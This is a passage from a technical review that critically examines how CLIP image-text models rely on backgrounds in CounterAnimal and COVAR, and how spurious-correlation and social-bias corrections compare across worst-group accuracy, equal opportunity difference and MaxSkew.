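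Chance can't explain a 30-point drop, but it probably made the drop larger. CLIP models with the same encoder but different training data had drops of 22 to 24 points. When Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt with the average of OpenAI's 80 templates, the drop for the model used to select the photographs shrank to 23.5 points. They interpret this as a sign that the dataset mainly overfits the prompt rather than the model. They also acknowledge overfitting for a few animals that other models classified more accurately in the hard group than in the easy one. For beavers, the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M scored 75.7% on the easy photographs and 85.0% on the hard ones.

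The CounterAnimal paper responds to the selection problem mainly by saying that the bias towards CLIP was intended. To show that the procedure can expose any model's shortcuts, the paper repeats it with an ImageNet ResNet-50 and calls the result CounterAnimal-I. The table gives drops in percentage points, averaged where a row covers several models.

| Models | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
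| CLIP ViT-B/32 that chose CounterAnimal | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| Four other CLIP ViT-B/32 models | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| Ten CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 models | 15.6 | 15.5 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 that chose CounterAnimal-I | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Fourteen other ImageNet models | 13.9 | 21.5 |

The ranking reverses, so the finding that ImageNet models are more robust depends on which model was used to choose the photographs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two families learn different shortcuts. But the ten CLIP models with smaller patches do just as badly on photographs chosen using an ImageNet model as on those chosen using a CLIP model. These ten models do lose accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photographs, but the results show little sign of a weakness specific to CLIP.

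Testing many models doesn't show why the hard photographs are hard, because all the models are tested on the same ones. A vulture in a tree has folded wings and may sit behind branches, while a vulture in the sky shows its outline. A model that ignored backgrounds could still misclassify one of these views more often.

### Backgrounds in the web data

If CLIP learned these shortcuts from the web, the easy backgrounds should be more common there. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger version of the same collection, for each animal's name and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. The easy background is more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. Polar bears, for example, appear on snow 17 times and on grass once. Arctic foxes are an exception, with 23 images on snow and 26 on grass.

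The table's vulture counts compare grass with sky, while the dataset compares sky with trees. If the search tool ranks images by their CLIP embeddings, it may also skew the counts toward the backgrounds that CLIP associates with an animal's name.

The paper also proves that CLIP's loss can produce such a shortcut, under these assumptions:

- Two numbers, one for the class and one for the background, determine both the image and its caption, apart from noise.
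- The background matches the class in almost every training pair.
- The background signal is stronger than the class signal and varies less.
- Both encoders are linear, have very high-dimensional inputs and train on a simplified version of CLIP's loss.

Let the class signal average ±1 with variance σ², and let the background signal have strength μ and variance s². If p is the share of training pairs in which class and background match, the error on mismatched test images is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and

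κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √( (1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s² )

With σ = 1, s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p close to 1, κ is −0.4. The model gets at least 66% of mismatched images wrong and, by a similar formula, at least 98% of matched images right. The theorem requires μ to be at least (σ² + 2)/2, which makes κ zero or negative when p is close to 1. Its guarantee of at least 50% error on mismatched images therefore depends on assuming that the background is dominant.

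The search counts suggest that real data is less extreme. Several hard backgrounds are nearly as common as the easy ones, so p would be well below 1 for those animals. The theorem also doesn't compare CLIP's loss with ordinary supervised training, so Wang and colleagues rely on experiments for that. On colored digits with perfect captions, the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy. CLIP's loss did help on the colored objects, where fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 with it and plain captions gave 21.0% accuracy on the unfamiliar colors, compared with 1.3% for supervised training.

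### Class names

ImageNet models learned these 1,000 classes, including the differences between similar species, from more than a million labelled photographs. CLIP relies on the class names, some of which are unusual. ImageNet's labels for the polar bear and the dipper, a bird, begin with "ice bear" and "water ouzel".

A few animals' names include the easy background, as "water snake" does. The CLIP model that chose the photographs recognised 68.9% of water snakes on water and 1.2% on the ground, the largest drop of any animal. The LAION search found 34 images of water snakes on water and 29 on the ground, a small imbalance that can hardly explain a drop of 68 points. The word "water" in the prompt is a more likely cause, because it could pull the class embedding towards scenes with water, whatever the training photographs showed.

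Wang and colleagues don't address this objection directly. They defend the ImageNet label list as suitable because it includes all 45 animals, and as realistic because a model in the open world faces many candidates. Cutting the list to the 20 most confusable names left the drops almost unchanged, but the names stayed the same. They list tests beyond ImageNet as a possible extension.

Two experiments would help separate the effect of the names from that of the encoder. One is to repeat the test with scientific names or other common names. The other is to train a linear probe on CLIP's frozen embeddings of ImageNet images, so that CLIP and the ImageNet models learn the classes from the same labelled photographs.

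### What kind of errors CLIP makes

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined CLIP's mistakes on CounterAnimal one at a time, using a ViT-B/16:

1. Group the image's patches into clusters with similar embeddings.
2. Stop the encoder from attending to one cluster, and measure how far the image's similarity to the predicted class falls. Repeat this for every cluster to build a map of the regions that matter.
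3. Outline the foreground objects with a segmentation model.
4. Count the error as background-driven if the map overlaps more with the background than with the foreground.
5. For the remaining errors, ask GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct classes look alike.

The maps identify regions that affect CLIP's predictions. On ImageNet, deleting these regions reduced accuracy faster than deleting those marked by any competing method.

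CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. These appear to be shares of the errors rather than of all photographs, because the accuracies and error rates in the paper's later tables add up to more than 100%. If so, the background caused errors on about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, accounting for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of errors.

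Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that CLIP often confuses the correct name with close alternatives. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is 15.1 points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones when only its first choice counts, but only 2.9 points less accurate when the correct name can be anywhere in its top five. For about three-quarters of its errors on hard photographs, the correct name is in the top five.

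But confusing similar species and relying on the background are not mutually exclusive. Take an invented photograph of a polar bear on grass, and suppose the similarities divide neatly between animal and background:

| Class | From the animal | From the grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Brown bear | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

CLIP answers "brown bear", and 87% of the image's similarity to that class comes from the animal. The method would count this as a confusion between similar classes, even though CLIP would have been right without the grass. A map of the difference between the two classes' scores would show the background's effect. Agarwal and colleagues sorted errors using maps of similarity to the predicted class only, so their method probably underestimates how often the background determines the answer when two classes have close scores.

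Their analysis also does not explain the extra errors on the hard photographs. If the mix of errors is about the same in both sets, confusions between similar species must also be more common in the hard set. Unusual backgrounds could cause these extra confusions, but so could poses or viewpoints that happen to occur with those backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of flamingos, whose poses differ between the two sets.

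### COVAR and the effect of editing

Changing the background while keeping the animal would separate these causes. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place the subject of each in 20 settings, from a desert to a living room. They then varied size, viewpoint and position to make COVAR, a dataset of 396,000 images.

ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the images with edited backgrounds than on the originals. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels. The method attributed 15.6% of errors to the background, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal.

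Some of this drop may come from the editing. Emu2 was instructed to leave the subject intact, but a generative model can still blur fur, alter a beak or produce odd lighting. The paper describes no control for such damage. According to its error analysis, background-driven errors account for only a small part of the drop. CLIP got 47.8% of the edited images wrong, and background-driven errors affected about 7.5% of all edited images. The corresponding figure for the originals is about 2%, if these classes resemble ImageNet as a whole. Other kinds of error would then account for about 18 of the 23.8 points. These could include editing damage and mistakes between similar classes where the background determined the prediction.

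COVAR already contains the images needed to control for the effect of editing. Its 20 settings include a calm ocean, a savanna, a snowy landscape and a railway track, which are normal surroundings for a great white shark, a zebra, a polar bear and an electric locomotive, respectively. The accuracy lost when subjects are edited into their normal surroundings would estimate the damage from editing, and any further loss in unusual settings would be closer to the effect of the background.

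The wrong labels CLIP predicts are better evidence that it relies on backgrounds than the size of the accuracy drop. When images were edited to show a railway track, CLIP often predicted a locomotive or a bullet train, whatever the object was. It labeled a barn spider on a beach as a crab. Random damage to the subject would not produce errors that match the new background.

Shrinking the object and filling in more scenery around it lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the background-driven share of its errors from 15.6% to 33.9%. CounterAnimal leaves out photos in which the animal is small, so it may miss the cases where CLIP relies most on the background.

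### SigLIP 2 and other encoders

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 encoders on COVAR, including SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025. SigLIP models have the same two-encoder design as CLIP but judge each image–text pair separately instead of choosing among all the pairs in a batch. The table shows results on the edited backgrounds as percentages. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the background-driven share.

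| Encoder | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| DataComp-1B ViT-B/32 | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| DataComp-1B ViT-L/14 | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.5 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8 | 36.0 | 16.3 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9 | 20.3 | 7.1 |
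| SigLIP 2 SO/14 | 63.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2 | 15.9 | 5.5 |

SigLIP 2 is more accurate than OpenAI's encoders here, but the background accounts for a larger share of its errors. The ViT-B/16 version makes about as many background-driven errors as the first SigLIP, and the version with 32-pixel patches makes more than any other encoder in the table.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated data such as DataComp reduces reliance on the background, but their figures for ViT-B/32 show the opposite, with a background-driven share of 23.6% for DataComp and 14.0% for OpenAI's data. The four ViT-L/14 models at standard resolution have shares between 15.7% and 17.1%, which are too close together for us to infer much about training data.

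### Fixes on the hard photographs

Yeo and colleagues tested several training-free corrections on CounterAnimal's hard set with OpenCLIP encoders. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| TextSpan | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| Calibrated projection | 52.9 | 60.0 | 70.4 |
| RoboShot | 53.5 | 65.8 | 72.1 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

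Three of the four methods lower accuracy on CounterAnimal with every encoder. Locate-Then-Correct raises it by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, whereas it raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 21 to 30 points. With ViT-B/16, it correctly classifies about 24 more of the 5,926 photographs.

The paper also reports the gap between easy and hard accuracy for each method. For each encoder, the gap and the hard accuracy add up to the same total for every method, to within rounding (81.9% with ViT-L/14, for example). Yeo and colleagues must have subtracted each method's hard accuracy from the unedited model's easy accuracy, so the gaps add no information beyond the hard accuracies. The results therefore don't show whether a correction lowered accuracy on the easy photographs.

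Yeo and colleagues also had to adapt the corrections to a task with 1,000 classes. For Locate-Then-Correct, they reused the spurious heads found on Waterbirds. Strengthening the class heads required pairs of classes to contrast, so they used the labelled easy photographs to find the class that CLIP most often confused with each animal, such as the arctic fox for the polar bear. CLIP's initial prediction then determined which pair's text descriptions to apply. RoboShot and calibrated projection used the same pairs.

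This procedure in effect compares two similar species a second time, which could raise accuracy without reducing reliance on the background. TextSpan tests background removal more directly, because it only removes heads that seem to encode locations, and it lost 1.3 to 3.6 points. If most errors on the hard photographs are confusions between similar species, removing location information would correct few of them. It may also discard useful evidence, because the hard backgrounds are still places where the animals live and can help rule out many of the other 999 classes.

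Changing the encoder improves accuracy far more than any of these corrections. In Wang and colleagues' results, replacing a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B with one trained on DFN-2B raises accuracy on the hard group from 53.2% to 70.6%.

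## Spurious-correlation fixes tested on social-bias metrics

Most corrections that worked on Waterbirds helped little or not at all on the animal photographs in CounterAnimal. Photographs of people also test whether these methods carry over, but papers on social bias usually report equal opportunity difference or MaxSkew instead of worst-group accuracy. A method that improves one of these measures may leave another unchanged or make it worse.

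### How the three measures are related

On CelebA, equal opportunity difference compares the accuracies for blond women and blond men. If worst-group accuracy is w, both lie between w and 1, so

|equal opportunity difference| ≤ 1 − w

A contrastive adapter with 90% worst-group accuracy on CelebA therefore has an accuracy difference of at most 10 points between groups. Conversely, a 19-point difference means that worst-group accuracy is at most 81%.

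A classifier can have a small equal opportunity difference and be no more accurate than chance, since a coin flip has an expected difference of zero. Raising worst-group accuracy can even increase the difference. Suppose a classifier recognises 75% of blond women and 75% of blond men, and a correction raises these rates to 97% and 85%. If the classifier is right about at least 85% of non-blond women and at least 85% of non-blond men, worst-group accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, but the equal opportunity difference rises from 0 to 12 points.

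MaxSkew has no such link to accuracy. In a collection with 200 blond men and 2,400 blond women, a perfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 100% and an equal opportunity difference of zero. Yet 92% of the people it labels blond are women, which gives a MaxSkew of log(0.923/0.5) = 0.61. To reach a MaxSkew of zero over its top 1,000 results, a search for blond people would have to return 500 men, at least 300 of whom would not be blond.

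The conflict remains when the reference point changes. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares each gender's share of the results with its share of the collection instead of an equal share. If 58% of the collection were women, as in CelebA's training set, the perfect classifier would still score log(0.923/0.58) = 0.46.

Worst-group accuracy is undefined for many social-bias queries because they have no correct answers. For example, nobody can say which faces in FairFace belong to "a smart person". Gerych and colleagues therefore leave the accuracy column of one table blank for stereotype queries. MaxSkew requires only demographic labels, so researchers can compute it for any query.

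*From Global to Local* (2025), a paper on how CLIP's social biases transfer, also uses two separate measures, MaxSkew and a comparison of how often CLIP finds the right caption for each demographic group. Like equal opportunity difference, the second measure is zero even when CLIP does equally badly for every group.

### High cheekbones and intrinsic dependence

Dehdashtian and colleagues divide biases into two kinds. In a spurious correlation, the class and the protected attribute are linked in the dataset but independent in the population. In an intrinsic dependence, they are linked in the population too. Their example of the first is hair color and sex, and their example of the second is high cheekbones and sex, because they describe cheekbones as typically higher in men.

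They tested the second kind by training classifiers to recognise CelebA's "high cheekbones" label and comparing the true positive rates for men and women. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, then the absolute equal opportunity difference in points.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.5 / 5.8 | 48.8 / 2.8 |
| Linear probe | 84.8 / 19.0 | 84.8 / 14.0 |
| ERM adapter | 85.3 / 11.0 | 84.6 / 14.0 |
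| DFR, subsampled | 83.2 / 4.2 | 84.1 / 7.4 |
| DFR, upsampled | 83.6 / 4.1 | 84.1 / 6.6 |
| Contrastive adapter | 84.2 / 1.0 | 83.6 / 6.3 |

Dehdashtian and colleagues observe that most of the trained methods seem to amplify the bias in CLIP's original features. This comparison makes the zero-shot classifier look better than it is. Its accuracy is about 50% on a two-class task, so it barely recognises high cheekbones, and random guessing would produce an even smaller difference between groups.

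The linear probe is a better baseline because it has learned the task. Compared with the probe, upsampled DFR cuts the difference by 78% with the ResNet-50 and by 53% with ViT-L/14, and loses about one point of accuracy. The contrastive adapter does better than upsampled DFR with the ResNet-50, but leads by only 0.3 points with ViT-L/14. The table doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so such a small lead is weak evidence that the adapter is better with ViT-L/14.

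The paper's results don't establish its conclusion that existing methods handle intrinsic dependence less well than spurious correlation. It evaluates hair color predictions by worst-group accuracy and cheekbone predictions by equal opportunity difference, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

There is also little reason to expect DFR to treat the two cases differently. It balances the groups in the training data, which breaks the link between label and gender whatever caused it. A perfect classifier has an equal opportunity difference of zero even when the label is more common in one gender, so the dependence does not prevent a good score. That dependence should matter more for methods that erase gender from the embeddings, because if cheekbones differ between men and women, erasing gender also erases some evidence about cheekbones.

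### Faces or labels?

CelebA's labels are weak evidence that the dependence reflects facial structure. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found a correlation of 0.68 between "high cheekbones" and "smiling" across the dataset's 202,599 images. Smiling raises the cheeks, so annotators may often have labeled raised cheeks as high cheekbones. A gender difference in the label could then reflect how often men and women smile for photographers.

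The labels also don't support the claim that men have higher cheekbones. When Park and He clustered the attributes by their correlations, "high cheekbones" fell into a cluster with heavy makeup, lipstick and earrings, and "male" into another with facial hair and neckties. This is only indirect evidence about gender, since "high cheekbones" may be in the first cluster because of its link with smiling.

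*CAT* (2022), a paper on fair classification of facial attributes, sorts CelebA's attributes differently. It puts both high cheekbones and blond hair among the attributes that are not related to sex but still produce dataset bias, whereas Dehdashtian and colleagues use the two as examples of opposite kinds of dependence. *CAT* also lists smiling among the attributes with little bias, which suggests that smiles alone do not explain the unequal errors on cheekbones.

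Annotators are another possible source. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) calls some CelebA labels gender-dependent because annotators applied them differently depending on the person's perceived gender. It distinguishes these from labels like earrings, which are more common among women but which annotators seem to apply the same way to everyone.

Comparing men and women with similar expressions would help separate these explanations. If the gender difference disappeared among people who are not smiling, it would come from the choice of photographs. If it remained, researchers would need to measure the faces to distinguish anatomy from the annotators' judgment. Until then, the results on high cheekbones show how methods handle a label linked to gender in CelebA, but calling that link "intrinsic" is an assumption.

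### Attractiveness in the Chicago Face Database

Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested the methods on the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 face photographs with ratings of each person's attractiveness. They labeled everyone with an above-average rating as attractive and used sex as the protected attribute. They used half of the images for training, a tenth for validation and the rest for testing.

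All the existing methods did very badly on the worst group. The contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy was 53.7 points below its average accuracy, and therefore at most 46.3%, which is worse than guessing. The training set has only 298 images, so this tests learning from little data as well as bias. The test set is also small, with roughly 239 images, or about 60 per group on average, so a group accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

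Zero-shot CLIP also does badly here. Dehdashtian and colleagues compared more than 100 public CLIP models, and several had a worst-group accuracy near zero, whatever their size or training data. Such a score doesn't necessarily indicate gender bias. A model that labeled everybody attractive would misclassify every person below the average rating, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero, but so would its equal opportunity difference. Accuracies for all four groups would show how much of the failure depends on sex.

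Attractiveness labels are opinions, which limits what even a perfect score would mean. Park and He found that annotators gave CelebA's "attractive" label to women more often than to men overall, but that the label was much more strongly linked to youth for women. They estimated that the share of women who received the label fell from 75% in the cluster with youth and makeup to 6% in the cluster with age, facial hair and heavier bodies, while the share of men fell from 28% to 10%. The second cluster contains few women, so these figures don't show that annotators would judge a man and a woman of similar appearance differently. But if annotators did hold women to a narrower standard, a classifier that copied their labels exactly would reproduce that standard and still have an equal opportunity difference of zero.

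### Projection and image search

Calibrated projection is the easiest of these corrections to apply to image search because it edits only text embeddings. Chuang and colleagues tested it on FairFace with their ten concept queries. Dehdashtian and colleagues list the results for gender and race alongside those for plain projection. The table shows MaxSkew@1000.

| Method | Gender, ViT-B/32 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/32 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
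|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.768 |
| Plain projection | 0.146 | 0.349 | 0.755 | 0.605 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.102 | 0.200 | 0.638 | 0.461 |

With ViT-B/32, calibration halves the gender skew, so the more common gender fills about 554 of the top 1,000 places, down from about 614. With ViT-L/14, calibration barely changes the skew (611 places), and plain projection raises the skew to 0.349, or about 709 places.

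The two encoders have exactly the same baseline gender skew, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. If the ViT-L/14 baseline is wrong, the size of the changes measured from it is wrong too. The comparison between plain and calibrated projection does not depend on the baseline.

The ViT-L/14 results can be roughly compared with worst-group accuracy. Calibration raised this encoder's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 3.3 points but barely changed its gender skew on FairFace. Its racial skew fell much further, from 0.768 to 0.461. This drop means that the most over-represented racial group went from about 308 to 227 of the top 1,000 places, where an equal share among FairFace's seven groups would be 143.

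### Occupations

Yeo and colleagues compared several corrections on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. They used 25 occupations to set up the methods and tested them on the other 152.

In the classification task, CLIP chooses between the correct occupation and one associated with the other gender, such as pilot and flight attendant. For each occupation, the bias score is the absolute difference in accuracy between pictures of men and pictures of women. This equals the equal opportunity difference, because every picture shows someone in that occupation. In the retrieval task, CLIP searches for pictures of an occupation, and MaxSkew@10 measures the gender balance of the first ten results.

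The table gives classification bias in points, then MaxSkew@10. "Worst ten" means the ten occupations on which the unedited encoder had the largest classification bias. TextSpan and Locate-Then-Correct (LTC) edit attention heads, and the last row shows the results of applying LTC's edits to random heads.

| Method | ViT-B/16, all | ViT-L/14, all | ViT-H/14, all | ViT-B/16, worst ten | ViT-L/14, worst ten | ViT-H/14, worst ten |
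|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 0.299 | 12.9 / 0.271 | 15.2 / 0.283 | 74.0 / 0.382 | 54.7 / 0.405 | 67.7 / 0.361 |
| Calibrated projection | 10.2 / 0.257 | 9.2 / 0.258 | 9.4 / 0.227 | 36.2 / 0.393 | 29.7 / 0.368 | 32.5 / 0.331 |
| RoboShot | 18.3 / 0.301 | 14.0 / 0.291 | 16.4 / 0.283 | 65.2 / 0.383 | 52.6 / 0.400 | 65.1 / 0.354 |
| TextSpan | 11.0 / 0.233 | 10.2 / 0.254 | 12.7 / 0.261 | 42.2 / 0.294 | 42.7 / 0.343 | 57.8 / 0.334 |
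| LTC | 9.4 / 0.219 | 9.8 / 0.214 | 10.1 / 0.226 | 10.0 / 0.172 | 18.0 / 0.204 | 27.4 / 0.245 |
| LTC, random heads | 12.2 / – | 14.6 / – | 15.0 / – | 30.5 / – | 35.3 / – | 33.4 / – |

The unedited encoders made most of their gender errors on male-dominated occupations. For example, CLIP recognised male lawyers much more often than female lawyers, but recognised male and female legal secretaries about equally well.

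Calibrated projection reduces classification bias with every encoder tested, but its effect on retrieval is smaller and less consistent. For the worst ten occupations with ViT-B/16, it halves classification bias but slightly increases retrieval skew, from 0.382 to 0.393.

Both halves of the table need a better baseline than the unedited model. The worst ten occupations are those on which the unedited encoder happened to look most biased, so almost any change to its predictions should reduce their scores. The random-head control confirms this, since editing random heads cuts ViT-B/16's bias on these occupations from 74.0 to 30.5 points, more than calibrated projection does. Over all occupations, random edits help much less, and with ViT-L/14 they increase the bias. The averages over all occupations are therefore better evidence that calibrated projection, TextSpan and LTC work.

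The retrieval metric covers only ten results, so chance alone can produce skew. If each result were equally likely to show a man or a woman, the ten would often split 6–4 or 7–3, and the average MaxSkew@10 would be 0.21. The unedited encoders score between 0.27 and 0.30 over all occupations, so most of their measured skew could be chance. Calibrated projection removes about a fifth of the skew above 0.21 with ViT-L/14, almost half with ViT-B/16 and three-quarters with ViT-H/14. LTC comes close to 0.21 with all three.

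### Why a classifier can improve more than a search

When a classifier compares two class prompts, a bias towards men that both prompts share cancels out. A search for lawyers uses only one prompt, so the bias remains and images of men rank higher.

Projection can leave this kind of bias in place. Gerych and colleagues prove that making a text embedding perpendicular to the gender direction does not make it equally similar to images of men and women. In two dimensions, let the gender direction be (1, 0) and the edited text embedding be (0, 1). A picture of a man at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.8 to the text, and a picture of a woman at (−0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.6. The text has no gender component, but the similarities still differ because the pictures also differ in the second coordinate. If two occupation prompts have the same gap, it cancels when a classifier compares the prompts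 for each image, but it still affects a search that ranks images for one prompt. Projection then improves the classifier more than the search.

### RoboShot's missing description

RoboShot increases average classification bias with all three encoders. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the language model that writes RoboShot's descriptions, because safety training may make the model less likely to name gender as a spurious difference between occupations.

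One of their ablations supports part of this explanation. RoboShot removes directions that the language model identifies as spurious and amplifies those it identifies as useful. When Yeo and colleagues skipped the removal step, average bias fell from 18.3 to 14.3 points with ViT-B/16, from 14.0 to 11.4 with ViT-L/14 and from 16.4 to 13.3 with ViT-H/14, so the removed directions were evidently the wrong ones. This doesn't show that safety training was the reason, since a language model prompted to compare pilots with flight attendants might mention uniforms and cockpits first.

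The comparison also favors calibrated projection because its user specifies gender as the bias to remove. Giving RoboShot the words "man" and "woman" would show whether its projection works when the bias is described correctly.

### Moving the corrections to FairFace

Yeo and colleagues applied the corrections from the occupation task to FairFace without further tuning, using the same ten concepts as Chuang and colleagues. They removed LTC's spurious heads but did not strengthen any others, because a query like "an evil person" has no classes to tell apart. The table gives MaxSkew@1000 for gender.

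| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.313 | 0.301 | 0.133 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.178 |
| TextSpan | 0.168 | 0.262 | 0.139 |
| LTC, head removal only | 0.168 | 0.262 | 0.120 |

Head removal transfers best on average, and LTC's version is the only correction that reduces the skew with every encoder. TextSpan and LTC have identical scores with the two smaller encoders, presumably because they remove the same heads. With ViT-L/14, however, calibrated projection does better than either.

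ViT-H/14 is an exception. Calibrated projection raises its skew from 0.133 to 0.178, or from about 571 to 597 of the top 1,000 places, and TextSpan raises it slightly to 0.139. LTC improves it by only seven places. This encoder started with much less skew than the others, so the methods had less to remove and could overcorrect more easily.

The calibrated projection in this experiment came from prompts about occupations, such as "male pilot" and "female pilot". These pairs may be a poor match for "evil" and "friendly", because the projection's performance on CelebA depended on prompt pairs that named the task's own classes.

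### Encoder, attribute or task?

Two retests of Chuang and colleagues' method help show what causes the failures, because each applies the method under several conditions. Gerych and colleagues searched for negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist", retrieved 500 images per query and measured skew relative to the gender shares in each collection. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) used neutral queries and the top 1,000 images in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*. They describe the method only as a projection, so they may have run the plain version. UTKFace is another collection of face photographs with demographic labels.

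| Paper | Encoder | Images | Gender MaxSkew before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerych and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | FairFace | 0.338 | 0.606 |
| Gerych and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | FairFace | 0.300 | 0.166 |
| Gerych and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | UTKFace | 0.308 | 0.447 |
| Gerych and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | UTKFace | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Gerych and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | CelebA | 0.749 | 0.296 |
| Gerych and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 0.702 | 0.223 |
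| Han and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | FairFace | 0.218 | 0.161 |
| Han and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | FairFace | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| Han and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | UTKFace | 0.114 | 0.179 |
| Han and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | UTKFace | 0.066 | 0.089 |

Changing only the encoder can reverse the result. With the same queries on FairFace, calibration nearly halves skew for ViT-L/14 but nearly doubles it for ViT-B/16. Encoder size doesn't explain this in any simple way, because in the original results the smaller encoder improved and the larger one gained almost nothing. Trained methods also depend on the encoder. For example, the contrastive adapter's difference on high cheekbones is 1.0 points with one encoder and 6.3 with another.

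The encoder alone can't explain the mixed results. With ViT-B/16 and the same queries, Gerych and colleagues found that calibration cut skew by more than half on CelebA but raised it on FairFace and UTKFace. The choice of queries may also matter, since Han and colleagues found an improvement on FairFace with the same encoder. A single test on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a correction will reduce skew elsewhere.

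Success with gender also does not carry over to other protected attributes. Han and colleagues found that the projection reduces ViT-B/16's gender skew on FairFace but raises its age skew from 0.657 to 0.777 when the prompts describe age. ViT-B/32 shows the same pattern, with age skew rising from 0.617 to 0.701, although Chuang and colleagues had reported a fall from 0.797 to 0.641 for that encoder. The two papers' baselines are quite different, probably because they used different prompts or other settings.

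Removing one bias can also increase another. Gerych and colleagues removed gender from hair-color queries on FairFace and then measured racial bias. Racial MaxSkew rose from 0.606 to 0.826 with plain projection and to 0.877 with calibration. Their table labels these values KL divergence, another measure of imbalance, and labels a smaller set MaxSkew. The headings must be swapped, because MaxSkew is the maximum of a set of log ratios and KL divergence is a weighted average of them, so KL divergence cannot be larger. Both measures rose, so the swap does not affect the finding.

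The clearest evidence about the task comes from hair-color queries on CelebA, for which Gerych and colleagues measured both skew and accuracy. Their accuracy measure was worst-group AUC, the lower of the AUROC scores for men and for women.

| Model | Correction | Worst-group AUC | Gender MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | 0.701 | 0.377 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Calibrated projection | 0.774 | 0.260 |
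| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 0.761 | 0.307 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Calibrated projection | 0.803 | 0.260 |
| FLAVA | None | 0.753 | 0.164 |
| FLAVA | Calibrated projection | 0.817 | 0.542 |

Accuracy and skew improve with both CLIP encoders. With FLAVA, accuracy improves by a similar amount, but the skew more than triples. AUC compares men only with men and women only with women, so adding 0.1 to every woman's score would leave it unchanged but could fill the top of the search results with women. A correction can therefore make the ranking within each gender more accurate while widening the gap between the two genders' scores.

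The gender projection can also reduce accuracy on image classification unrelated to people. When Han and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.1% with ViT-B/16 and from 63.4% to 60.4% with ViT-B/32. A system that applied the projection to every query would lose about three points of accuracy on these photographs, even if it reduced gender skew in searches for people.

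## Social-bias methods tested on worst-group accuracy

Methods designed to reduce social bias in CLIP could also improve its accuracy on the group it classifies worst, but few of the papers that propose them include a test of this. FairerCLIP (Dehdashtian et al.) is the main exception.

### What social-bias papers measure

In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to edit text embeddings so that "A person is eating salad" is equally similar to the versions with "woman" and "man". They measured MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace and on PATA, a set of 4,934 single-person photographs, and accuracy on ImageNet. With ViT-B/16, SANER cut gender skew for occupation queries on FairFace from 0.337 to 0.145, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 65.4% to 65.2%.

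Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, edited image and text embeddings together. They measured skew on FairFace, UTKFace and FACET, a collection of full-body photographs, and checked for damage on ImageNet and on Flickr photographs with captions. Their combined score, ABLE, is a harmonic mean:

ABLE = 2 / ( 1/accuracy + 1/exp(−MaxSkew) )

The accuracy here is ImageNet accuracy. Han and colleagues use the same datasets and score. None of these three papers tests its method on Waterbirds. ABLE would not detect an edit that made CLIP worse at recognizing men's hair color, since neither of its parts measures that.

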